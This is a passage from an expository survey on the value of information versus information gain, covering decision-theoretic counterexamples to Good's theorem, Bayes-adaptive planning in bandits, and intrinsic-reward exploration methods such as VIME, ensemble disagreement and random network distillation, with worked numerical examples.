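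Once the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected utility of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3. Gamma-maximin, a cautious rule, picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, so an agent that follows it will turn down the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, the agent should give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid learning which urn the coin selected.

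No single probability in the agent's set would lead to this refusal. For example, if the agent were sure that 90% of the marbles in one urn were black and 10% in the other, it would look and bet only if the coin had picked the first urn, which would raise its expected utility from 1 to 1.3. The refusal comes from the agent's rule, which uses one worst case if the coin picked the first urn and the opposite worst case if it picked the second.

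Bradley and Steele favor a more permissive rule, which discards an option only if another dominates it, rather than concluding that imprecise beliefs are irrational. An agent that follows this rule may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. According to earlier work that they discuss, no rule for imprecise beliefs does better. The urn case is therefore mainly an argument against gamma-maximin.

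An agent can also have precise probabilities but care about risk in a way that violates expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox, citing Lara Buchak's work on risk and evidence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences.

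Buchak's theory allows them. In a simple version, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990, so the agent takes the million.

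Suppose a lottery number from 1 to 100 decides the gamble. The number 1 pays nothing, 2 to 11 pay $5 million, and the rest pay $1 million. The agent can find out beforehand whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options pay the same. If not, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, and the agent takes it. So if the agent looks, it will gamble whenever the choice matters. Before looking, it ranks that plan below the certain million, so it should refuse to look, and would give up nearly 0.01 units of utility to avoid it. An agent that would still take the safe million after learning that the number is low has the same problem with the other pair of gambles.

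Some theorists treat such refusals as a reason to reject these preferences. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who suggest that a theory of rational choice perhaps should not permit paying to avoid free data. Neth replies that expected utility theory also permits this when the agent doubts its own updating. That makes the objection much weaker, but Ann refuses because she might make a mistake, whereas the risk-sensitive agent refuses even if it is certain to reason perfectly by its own standards.

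### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think that "look before you leap" is a faulty version of better advice, which is to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. An agent can do this by looking, but it could also program a computer to place a bet based on the answer, and never see the answer itself.

Their proof is simpler than Good's and assumes less. The possible rules include those that prescribe the same act for every answer, so an agent that can choose a rule still has all its original options, and its best option is at least as good as before. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences be consistent, so the advice also holds under many theories that allow the Allais preferences.

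This advice removes much of the conflict. Ann could program a machine to make a small bet on whichever side the first flip shows. She would expect $0.33 however much she doubted herself, so she only has reason to avoid seeing the flip before she bets. The cautious agent with the urns could order the bet for both urns and keep its expected utility of 1. The risk-sensitive agent could order the certain million whatever the lottery number. With the psychologist's boxes, the best rule is to ignore the note. In Osborne's game, a machine that responded to the state would still leave Player 2 worse off if Player 1 knew about it, because Player 1 would choose Top.

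The replies don't help an agent that has no such machine and must decide for itself after looking. Ann's case is then the most secure counterexample, because it requires only an agent that knows it might reason badly. The rain and the note are also still counterexamples, but only where someone has predicted the agent's behavior. Whether the clock, the urns and the Allais gambles are counterexamples depends on disputed views about evidence and rational preference. The spoiled novel and the game don't contradict the theorem, since the information in them isn't free, but an agent in either situation should still refuse it.

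### What a reward for information gain changes

An agent that wants information only for its use will therefore sometimes decline it, or pay to avoid it. An agent rewarded only for information gain might pass up one observation to make a more informative one, but it wouldn't refuse information to avoid losing a bet or doing worse in a game, because those outcomes don't affect its reward.

For an agent with both kinds of reward, the choice depends on the size of the bonus for information. Suppose a designer gives a fixed bonus per bit, in the same units as the other payoffs. The last column gives the bonus per bit at which the agent is indifferent between looking and refusing.

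| Case | Loss from looking | Expected information gain | Break-even bonus per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, with a 20% chance of error | 0.13 | 0.08 bits about the second flip | 1.63 |
| Osborne's game, with Player 1 aware | 1.25 | 1 bit about the state | 1.25 |
| The two urns, under gamma-maximin | 1.00 | 1 bit about which urn | 1.00 |
| The unmarked clock | 0.60 | 4.32 bits about the hand | 0.14 |

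The clock example requires the smallest bonus, even though looking at the clock guarantees a loss. A glance gives the agent a lot of information by ruling out 57 of the 60 positions, but the three that remain lead it to choose the wrong ticket.

If an agent pays to stay ignorant in one of these cases, an observer can conclude that information gain is not its only reward. The observer learns less about the rewards of an agent that looks at the clock and loses 60 cents, because that agent may have expected looking to help.

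## Optimal planning under uncertainty: exploration without a bonus

Good's theorem covers one free observation followed by one choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to act in order to learn, and an informative action may bring less reward than a familiar one, but the agent can use what it learns many times. This is the trade-off between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best).

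An agent that maximizes only task reward can settle the trade-off by planning, but it has to predict both where its actions will take it and what it will believe when it gets there. This is Bayes-adaptive planning, and it produces exploration without any reward for learning.

### Adding the belief to the state

Suppose first that the agent knows how its world works. The value of a state, V(s), is the most discounted reward it can expect from that state onwards. The Bellman equation defines this value in terms of the values of the states that could come next:

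V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' given s, a) × V(s')].

Here R is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s'. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities P can't solve this equation. It has only a belief b about which of many possible worlds it is in.

The solution is to treat the state and the belief together as one larger state, often called a hyper-state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to control theory in the 1960s and credit the name "Bayes-adaptive" to Michael Duff's work of 2002. The Bellman equation becomes

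V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' given s, b, a) × V(s', b')].

The probability of each next state is now an average over the possible worlds, weighted by the belief. The new belief b' is the old one conditioned on the move the agent has just seen. If the rewards are uncertain too, the agent averages over them and learns from them in the same way. The agent can calculate everything on the right-hand side, so it has turned an unknown problem into a known but much larger one.

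A policy that solves the equation is "Bayes-optimal", meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the agent's prior. An agent that already knew its world would usually do better. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track. The best plan starts with driving and braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this makes the first race slower.

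### A safe arm and an unknown arm

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull. Suppose there are two arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The unknown arm gives either 1 or 0, and the agent has no idea how often it gives 1, so its prior is uniform over all rates from 0 to 1. Rewards are not discounted.

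With this prior, after k successes in n pulls of the unknown arm, the probability that the next pull succeeds is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 after one success or drops to 1/3 after one failure.

With one pull left, the unknown arm is worth 0.5 and the safe arm 0.6. With two left, suppose the agent tries the unknown arm first. If it gives a reward, the agent pulls it again, for an expected 0.667. If not, the agent switches to the safe arm, for 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133, which is still less than the 1.2 from two safe pulls. Working backwards in this way gives the following values, assuming the agent plans optimally after its first pull.

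| Pulls left | Unknown arm first | Safe arm first | Value of seeing the first result | Better first pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0 | Safe |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 0.033 | Safe |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 0.083 | Safe |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 0.133 | Unknown |
| 5 | 3.087 | 3.033 | 0.153 | Unknown |

The fourth column shows how much the result of pulling the unknown arm adds to the agent's expected reward from its remaining pulls. Trying the arm lowers the immediate reward by 0.1, so it is worthwhile only when this value exceeds 0.1, which requires at least four pulls left. With four left, the agent pulls the unknown arm until it fails, then takes the safe arm from then on. If the unknown arm became available with only three pulls left, the agent would never try it.

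The first pull of the unknown arm provides the same amount of information in every row, roughly 0.28 bits about how often the arm pays. The value of that information ranges from 0 to 0.153 because the number of pulls left to use it differs between rows.

The agent may also stop exploring while it is still very uncertain. If the unknown arm really succeeds 90% of the time, the first pull has a one in ten chance of failing, and an agent with four pulls then abandons the better arm permanently. Someone who knew the arm's rate in advance could expect 0.68 per pull, or 2.72 over four pulls, compared with the agent's 2.433. The agent accepts this gap because it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain.

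### Why the value of information needs no term of its own

The Bellman equation for hyper-states contains no term for learning. Information has value because the agent can choose a different best action for each new belief b' it might end up with. This is Good's argument applied at every point in the plan.

Adding the value of information as a separate term would therefore count it twice. With three pulls left, an agent that added another 0.083 to the unknown arm's value would rate that arm at 1.867, pull it, and lose 0.017 in expectation.

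*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same rule generally: a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving uncertainty exceeds the expected cost of the action. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies the method to a goal other than a sum of rewards. Its agents plan over their beliefs to maximize the probability of meeting a formal specification.

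Some researchers add a reward for learning to the same framework. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a Bayes-adaptive process whose reward includes an intrinsic bonus that depends on the agent's belief, and note that their definition differs from the usual one. Their agent pursues more than task reward, although they design the bonus to fade to zero as the agent learns how its environment works.

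### Why agents have to approximate

The bandit is easy to solve because only the numbers of successes and failures matter, so three pulls of the unknown arm can lead to only four possible beliefs. But in most tasks the belief covers the effects of every action in every state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if any state can follow any other, each further step of lookahead multiplies the number of reachable hyper-states by the number of states. With 18 states, looking ten steps ahead gives about 3.6 trillion sequences to consider. Updating the belief can be just as hard, since the agent may have to average over infinitely many possible worlds.

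One shortcut is to keep the belief fixed while planning and update it only after each real action. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this as simple and effective, but the shortcut on its own removes the reason to explore. In the bandit, a planner with a fixed belief assigns the unknown arm an expected reward of 0.5 on every future pull, so it never tries the arm, however many pulls remain. *EUBRL* uses epistemic uncertainty to direct exploration instead.

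When a bandit's arms are independent and only the pulled arm changes, the agent can act optimally by calculating a Gittins index for each arm separately and pulling the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the payment from a safe arm that would leave the agent indifferent between the two, given that it can switch to the safe arm at any time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, the untested arm has an index of about 0.70, although its expected payment is only 0.5. A maze can't be divided into separate calculations as easily, because each action also changes which actions are available next.

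### Dearden's value of perfect information

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, estimate the value of information directly and add it to each action's expected reward. Their agent draws a sample of possible worlds from its belief and solves each one as if it were known. This gives a range of possible values for q(a), the total reward from taking action a and then acting optimally. The agent then asks how much it would gain by learning that the true value of q(a) is x:

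- If a is not the action that currently looks best, the gain is x − E[q(best)] when x is greater than E[q(best)].
- If a is the action that currently looks best, the gain is E[q(second best)] − x when x is less than E[q(second best)].
- Otherwise the gain is 0, because the agent would not change its choice.

The value of perfect information, VPI(a), is the average gain over all possible values of x. The agent takes the action with the highest E[q(a)] + VPI(a). Once the agent is confident about its options, every VPI is close to 0 and it takes the action with the highest expected value.

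With one pull left in the bandit, VPI for the unknown arm is 0.08, because its rate has a 40% chance of being above 0.6 and, when it is, the average excess is 0.2. The arm's score is 0.58, so the agent correctly pulls the safe arm. With two pulls left, the unknown arm scores 1.18 + 0.13 = 1.31 and the safe arm scores 1.28, so the agent explores. This is too early, since exact planning gives 1.133 for the unknown arm and 1.2 for the safe arm. The error arises because VPI treats one pull as if it revealed the arm's exact rate, when it provides only a single success or failure.

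The method can also miss the value of an action that only provides information. In the two-door problem, with a prize of 100 and even odds, suppose the agent can first spend 1 on either a perfect test or doing nothing. In each sampled world the agent already knows where the prize is, so both actions lead to 99, and VPI adds nothing to either. Exact planning gives 99 for the test and 49 for doing nothing. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is myopic, and say that replacing it with the actual value of information is their most challenging future direction.

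Dearden and colleagues tested the method on mazes in which an agent collects flags, delivers them for a reward of 1 each and loses 10 if it enters a trap. In the smaller maze, nearly all versions of the method earned more reward than prioritized sweeping, an established method that keeps a single best estimate of the world. They attribute this to caution, saying that after a few visits to the trap their agents judged it was probably bad and stopped testing it. The results are averages over only ten runs, and the larger maze had just 56 states.

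### Searching through imagined futures

Another approach is to plan several steps ahead but examine only a sample of the possible futures. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, developed a planner of this kind, called BAMCP. Before each real action, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw one possible world from the current belief.
2. Simulate a sequence of actions and results in that world, following a tree of the histories examined so far.
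3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate the remaining reward with a simple policy.
4. Use the total reward to update the average value of each action along the way.

To decide which branches to simulate, the planner favors actions that have done well so far and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return across the simulations. The bonus affects only the simulations, so the agent gets no reward for trying unfamiliar actions in the real world.

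The planner never updates the belief during a simulation, yet it still accounts for learning. Suppose it simulates the bandit thousands of times, drawing a new rate for the unknown arm each time. High rates are more likely to produce a success on the first pull, so they make up more of the simulations that continue from a success. The average rate in those simulations is 2/3, the same as conditioning on that success would give. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), 10,000 simulations of 50 steps each need 10,000 samples and one belief update, while earlier methods could need 500,000 samples and many updates.

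Guez and colleagues proved that the planner approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows, and confirmed this on bandit problems by comparing it with Gittins indices. On a different maze, a benchmark also named after Dearden, the planner earned an average total of 965, compared with 818 for a version of Dearden's method and 185 for a method that pays a bonus for rarely tried actions. On a simpler task, the bonus method earned 386, almost matching the planner's 388. The comparison with Dearden's method is less reliable because the figures for that method came from an earlier paper that gave no computing times.

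More recent work extends this kind of planning to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent starts from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on BAMCP. In *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), the agent uses its past experience to infer an approximate belief about how the world works, then plans with that belief.

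### Learning to represent the belief

When a task is too complicated for exact belief updates, a neural network can learn to approximate them. VariBAD, which Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains on many related tasks. One network reads the agent's history and produces a compact description of what the current task might be, including how uncertain it is. A second network chooses actions based on this description and the current state. (Some networks learn to explore from task reward with no explicit belief at all.)

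de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, combine a learned belief with planning by simulation. They tested the method on finding the maximum of an unknown function and on finding a goal in a small grid. In the grid, the agent did much better when it simulated 32 futures four steps ahead than when it simulated eight futures one step ahead. In the other task, more simulation made it slightly worse. The only method they compared it with did not learn at all, possibly because of poor tuning, so the experiments don't show that the new method is better than older ones.

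### Paying predicted reward in advance

Even with a good representation of the belief, an agent may struggle to learn that information is useful. For example, any reward for reading a map comes many steps later. The agent also can't discover what the map is worth until it knows how to use it, and it has to read the map to practice using it.

Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge Is Reward*, addresses this by paying the agent early for reward that its new knowledge lets it predict. The calculation uses a "cross-value", the reward an agent would get in one world by following the best policy for another. Suppose the agent stopped learning, drew one world at random from its belief and acted as if that world were the real one. Its expected reward is the value of current information, C. The payment at each step is then

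payment = task reward + γ × C(after) − C(before).

In the two-door example, suppose the test is free and there is no discounting. At even odds, the randomly drawn world matches the real one half the time, so C is 50. A perfect test raises C to 100, and the agent immediately receives a reward of 50. Opening the correct door then earns 0, because the 100 already counted in C is subtracted from the prize of 100. Reading about an old coin toss leaves C unchanged and earns nothing. Ambrogioni contrasts this approach with curiosity rewards, which reward information for its own sake.

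An early payment can still overstate what information is worth. The 80% test is worth 0 to an agent that is already 90% confident in one door. But the test raises C from 82 to about 85 on average, so the agent receives about 3 for looking, then 3 less on average when it opens the door. Over a whole episode, the changes in C cancel except for its starting value, so the total payment is the task reward minus that value. No action can affect the starting value, so the best plan stays the same.

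Ambrogioni tested the scheme in a T-shaped maze, where one arm gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives a penalty of 7, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm has the reward. An agent trained on the ordinary rewards learned to approach the arms but stop short of them, collecting nothing. With the early rewards, the agent learned in most of 15 runs to visit the cue and then go to the correct arm.

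In a second test, an agent searched a grid whose central cell held a "treasure map" with information about the rewards in every cell. Only the agent that was rewarded early learned to visit the map. On a 7×7 grid, it collected an average reward of 15.3, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative. On a 3×3 grid, where a map is less necessary, the averages were 10.8 and 10.4. These tasks are small and allow exact belief updates. In the grid test, the agents trained on ordinary rewards also used a different kind of network, which may explain part of the difference.

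## How information gain is computed and paid as a reward

Planning over beliefs soon takes too much computation, so designers of reinforcement learning systems often add a bonus for learning to the reward at each step. They then need a formula for how much the agent has learned, or is about to learn, that takes little computation and can be evaluated often.

### Lindley's measure and Bayesian surprise

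The usual starting point is older than reinforcement learning. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory to measure how much an experiment tells us about an unknown quantity θ, such as the bias of a coin. He applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The measure is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior:

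I = H(θ) − Σ P(x) × H(θ given x), summed over the possible results x.

Machine learning researchers came to the same quantity from the other side. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes work from 1995 that rewarded a program in proportion to its Bayesian surprise, a name that Baldi and Itti introduced in 2005. The expected value of this surprise is

Σ P(x) × Σ P(θ given x) × log [P(θ given x) / P(θ)],

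where the outer sum runs over results and the inner one over values of θ. Three steps show that this equals Lindley's measure.

1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the expression splits into a part with log P(θ given x) and a part with −log P(θ).
2. The first part is minus the average entropy of the posterior.
3. In the second part, only P(θ given x) depends on the result, and its average over all results is the prior. (Good's proof relies on the same fact.) This part is therefore −Σ P(θ) × log P(θ), the entropy of the prior.

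The information gain also equals the entropy of the result minus the average entropy the result would have if the agent knew θ. For the detective's first flip, this gives 0.9544 − 0.9056 = 0.0488 bits, as before. This form is often easier for a program to compute, because it can measure its uncertainty about the next observation more easily than its uncertainty about a whole model of the world.

Bayesian surprise differs from Shannon surprise, which measures only how improbable a result was. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) shows that Bayesian surprise can't be calculated from Shannon surprise alone. An agent that is certain a coin is fair has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit at every flip and a Bayesian surprise of 0.

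Lindley contrasted his way of comparing experiments with Blackwell's, and the two-door game shows why the difference matters. When the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, the lopsided test provides 0.31 bits of information about where it is, and the 80% test provides 0.28. But the 80% test leads to a higher expected utility, 80 compared with 75.

### VIME: a reward for changed beliefs

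The detective can calculate a posterior over two coins by hand. A neural network may have millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the exact posterior over all of them is out of reach. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation. VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Instead of one value for each weight, the network stores a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together, the curves represent the agent's belief about how its world works. At each step:

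1. The agent acts and observes the next state.
2. It calculates how the bell curves would shift to fit this one observation.
3. It computes the divergence of the new curves from the old ones and adds it up over all weights.
4. It divides the total by a typical (median) value from recent attempts.
5. It multiplies the result by a number η and adds it to the task reward.

Periodically, the network trains on random samples of stored experience, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the combined reward.

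For a single weight, the divergence is

ln(σ_old / σ_new) + [σ_new² + (μ_new − μ_old)²] / (2 × σ_old²) − 1/2.

If the mean moves by one old standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the information gain is 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.72 bits. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation halves, the gain is 0.46 bits. The agent therefore earns a bonus both when its estimate shifts and when it becomes more certain.

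The approximation gives each weight a separate curve, so the belief can't represent a link such as "if this weight is high, that one must be low". The network predicts states but not task rewards, so the agent gets no information-gain reward for learning where the task rewards are. VIME also rewards the surprise that actually occurred, and these rewards average out to the information gain only if results occur as often as the agent predicts. If the detective's coin is rigged, the average surprise from the first flip is 0.042 bits, not 0.049.

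Linke and colleagues also tested a simpler, related bonus: the size of the change in a predictor's weight. In their test, this change equals the prediction error times the learning rate. If the rate never falls, random results keep changing the weight and the agent keeps receiving the bonus, so the predictors had to lower their own learning rates.

### Disagreement among several models

A small committee of ordinary networks can take the place of a distribution over weights. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict the next state, or more exactly a list of features extracted from it. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

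bonus(s, a) = (1/K) × Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − average prediction‖², summed over the K networks.

Suppose the five networks predict that a ball will roll 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 meters if the agent pushes it. The bonus is 2, and the agent can compute it before acting because the formula doesn't include the actual next state. After enough pushes, all five networks predict the average distance, and the bonus drops to 0 even if the ball never stops in the same place twice.

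Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used this property to plan ahead. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model: a network that compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Train the world model on all experience so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the compact state and the action.
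3. Train an exploration policy on imagined sequences inside the world model, with disagreement as the reward.
4. Follow that policy in the real environment to collect new experience.

An agent with a VIME bonus finds out that a place was informative only after going there, when there may be little left to learn. A Plan2Explore agent plans routes to places that it expects to be informative. It explores without task reward. When the designer later supplies a reward function, the agent trains a separate policy for the task inside the same world model.

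Sekar and colleagues derive the disagreement bonus from the second form of Lindley's measure, total uncertainty minus noise. They assume the noise is equally large everywhere, so only the total uncertainty depends on the action. Total uncertainty has no convenient formula, but it grows as the networks' predictions move apart, so they use the variance of those predictions instead.

The assumption matters where noise varies. If the uncertainty and the noise both follow bell curves, one observation provides ½ × log₂(1 + V/N) bits, where V is the variance from not knowing the right model and N is the variance of the noise. With V = 1 and N = 1, this is 0.5 bits. With V = 1 and N = 100, it is 0.007 bits, because one very noisy reading reveals little about which model is right. The disagreement bonus is 1 in both cases. Sekar and colleagues note that this bonus still measures information about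 the average outcome when noise varies, but it then overstates how much a single observation can provide. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) uses a bonus that includes the logarithm, but it also assumes a fixed noise level.

All five networks can also make the same mistake, in which case the bonus is 0 and gives the agent no reason to check.

### Prediction error and random network distillation

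Committees are expensive. In the comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and a single predictor had 2.65 million. The cheaper method rewards the agent for the error of one predictor:

bonus = ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

The best-known version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which trains a network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. The features the network learns represent what the agent's actions affect and leave out much of the rest.

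Prediction error differs from information gain. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience of similar situations, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first makes error a useful sign of novelty, but a bonus for prediction error rewards all four, so randomness can attract agents that receive it.

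Their own method, random network distillation, removes the second and third causes by changing what the agent has to predict. A "target" network with random, frozen weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers for the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the remaining error:

bonus(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖².

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, and a suitably designed predictor could match it. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has seen few observations like this one. But the target's outputs are arbitrary, so learning to predict them teaches the agent nothing about how its world works. Suppose one of two levers opens a door, and the agent has often seen the door both open and closed. The bonus is near 0 because every observation is familiar, even if the agent has not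 worked out which lever opens the door.

The following table compares the methods on a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, after the agent has seen enough flips to have nothing left to learn.

| Method | What the agent computes | When it can compute it | Bonus per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | Change in the distribution over weights | After the flip | Near 0 |
| Disagreement | Variance of several predictions | Before the flip | Near 0 |
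| Prediction error | Squared error of one prediction | After the flip | 0.25 |
| Random network distillation | Squared error in copying a random network | After the flip | Near 0 |

The single predictor does as well as it can by predicting 0.5, and it is wrong by 0.5 every time.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, the expected error in random network distillation matches the variance of an ensemble. In that limit, the variance depends on which inputs the networks trained on but not on the answers they learned, so an arbitrary target works as well as a real one. With a specially constructed target, the errors also reproduce the uncertainty of exact Bayesian inference. Random network distillation takes less compute than either of the other methods.

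The proof covers an idealized case, since infinitely wide networks of this kind don't learn features from data as practical ones do. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that in practice the bonus is a distance with no clear unit, and that no rule determines how fast it should shrink with repeated visits. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on choosing suitable random weights, and that the bonus can disappear as the predictor generalizes.

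### Parameters, hidden states and the value of actions

Anyone defining a bonus for information also has to specify what the information is about. The detective's first flip provides 0.049 bits about which coin it is but only 0.003 bits about how the next flip will land. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) treats these as two separate measures. Lindley's measure is the information about which coin it is.

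VIME and disagreement bonuses reward information about fixed parameters, the rules of the world. An agent may also need to know the current hidden state. Suppose someone hides the prize at random before each round of the two-door game. Even after the agent learns that the test is right 80% of the time, each reading provides 0.28 bits about where the prize is and is worth 30. But the reading provides no information about the parameters, so a parameter bonus gives no reward for it.

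Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, rewards information about the hidden state. An active inference agent chooses actions with low "expected free energy". In its usual form, this score falls when the agent expects observations that it prefers, and when it expects observations that will reveal the hidden state. Some versions also reward information about parameters. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separated the theory's method of inference from its objective and found that the same method can be used with other objectives, including knowledge seeking. So even in active inference, the designer chooses whether to reward information about the state.

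Some details of the hidden state don't affect any choice. If a coin lies under a cup beside the doors, lifting the cup provides 1 bit of information about the state but none about which door to open. A bonus for information about the value of actions would not reward lifting the cup. Sukhija and colleagues move partway towards such a bonus by having their networks predict task reward as well as the next state. Task reward and the next state together determine the value of every action, but their bonus also rewards information about details that affect no decision.

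*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses action values more directly. Its method, DEVOTE, trains a value function to predict how much of the kind of error produced by random network distillation the agent will encounter, so that the agent can head for distant, unfamiliar places. The signal still measures novelty rather than bits of information about which action is best.

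Even information about action values is not always useful. If an agent is already 90% confident in the left door, the 80% test provides about 0.1 bits about which door is better but does not increase the agent's expected reward. Dearden's value of perfect information avoids this problem because it measures reward instead of bits.

Some rewards use mutual information but don't depend on whether the agent learns anything. Empowerment, which Belikov (2026) reviews in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's action and the next state. In an open grid cell with four moves, empowerment is 2 bits, even for an agent that knows the grid perfectly.

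### How the model determines the amount

The number of bits also depends on which possibilities the agent's model allows. The detective, who considers only a fair coin and one particular rigged coin, gains 0.049 bits from the first flip. Someone who thinks every bias equally likely gains 0.279 bits from the same flip, and someone who is certain that the coin is fair gains none.

A model may also be unable to represent what there is to learn. Suppose a machine alternates strictly between heads and tails. If the agent's model gives every flip the same probability of heads, it will settle on 50% and the bonus will fade, even though the next result is perfectly predictable. A model that takes the previous flip into account could find the pattern in a few flips. *Driven by Compression Progress* similarly argues that simple probabilistic methods miss regularities that a more general search over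 programs could find.

For a neural network, the model includes its design, its starting weights and its input features. Two agents with different networks can therefore receive different bonuses for the same experience. When the bonus drops to 0, the agent's model has stopped changing, but another model might still learn a good deal about the world.

### The weight on the bonus, and why the bonus keeps changing

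When designers add a bonus to task reward, they have to set η in

total reward = task reward + η × bonus.

If the bonus is in bits, η is the most task reward the agent will give up for one bit. In the earlier bandit with one pull left, the unknown arm is worth 0.1 less than the safe arm, but pulling it provides 0.279 bits about its rate. If η is above 0.1 / 0.279 ≈ 0.36, the agent pulls the unknown arm, even though it can't use what it learns. Houthooft and colleagues report that their agents put exploration ahead of task reward when η was too high, and that the bonus made no difference when η was too low. They found that a wide range of values in between worked well.

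The size of the raw bonus varies greatly between tasks and over training, so designers usually rescale it. VIME divides the bonus by its recent median, while Burda and colleagues divide by a running standard deviation. The divisor shrinks as the agent learns less from each step, so the agent receives more reward per bit late in training than early on. Sukhija and colleagues instead propose adjusting the weight on their bonus automatically.

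Burda and colleagues also estimate future task reward and future bonus separately before adding them. In their main setup, the estimate of task reward stops at the end of a game, while the estimate of the bonus continues into the next game. If both stopped there, an agent might avoid a risky jump towards an unseen room, because losing the game would mean missing all the novelty it could have found later.

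A further difficulty is that the bonus depends on past data. For the unknown arm, the expected information gain from one more pull changes as follows:

| Pulls so far | Successes | Gain from the next pull (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.007 |

The arm and the action are the same in every row, but the bonus falls by a factor of about 40. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that reward depends only on the state and the action. An agent that has learned to expect a high bonus in some room may therefore keep going back after it has nothing left to learn there.

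Treating the belief as part of the state would solve this problem but bring back the large calculation the bonus was meant to avoid. Sukhija and colleagues treat the bonus as an ordinary reward and say this works very well in practice. Plan2Explore reduces the problem by recomputing the bonuses from its latest networks each time it trains in imagination.

Recent systems still rely on these ideas, which date from 2016 to 2020. MaxInfoRL adds an information bonus, estimated with an ensemble, to several standard algorithms. DEVOTE uses a distribution of random networks instead of the single one in random network distillation. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes DySCOVER, a robotics system whose world model supplies a curiosity signal that guides the robot towards observations that will improve its vision network. The main test is how well that network reconstructs images from a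 separate set it has not seen. The designers want better knowledge in this system, so the reward for learning is nearly the same as the task reward.

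## What can be proved about the gap between value and information gain

When an agent's task is to have accurate beliefs, the value of information and the information gain can be equal. For other tasks, the information gain limits the value of a piece of evidence but does not determine it. If the agent is given a bonus for learning, the gap between the two sets how much reward it might give up for knowledge it can't use.

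### When the two are equal

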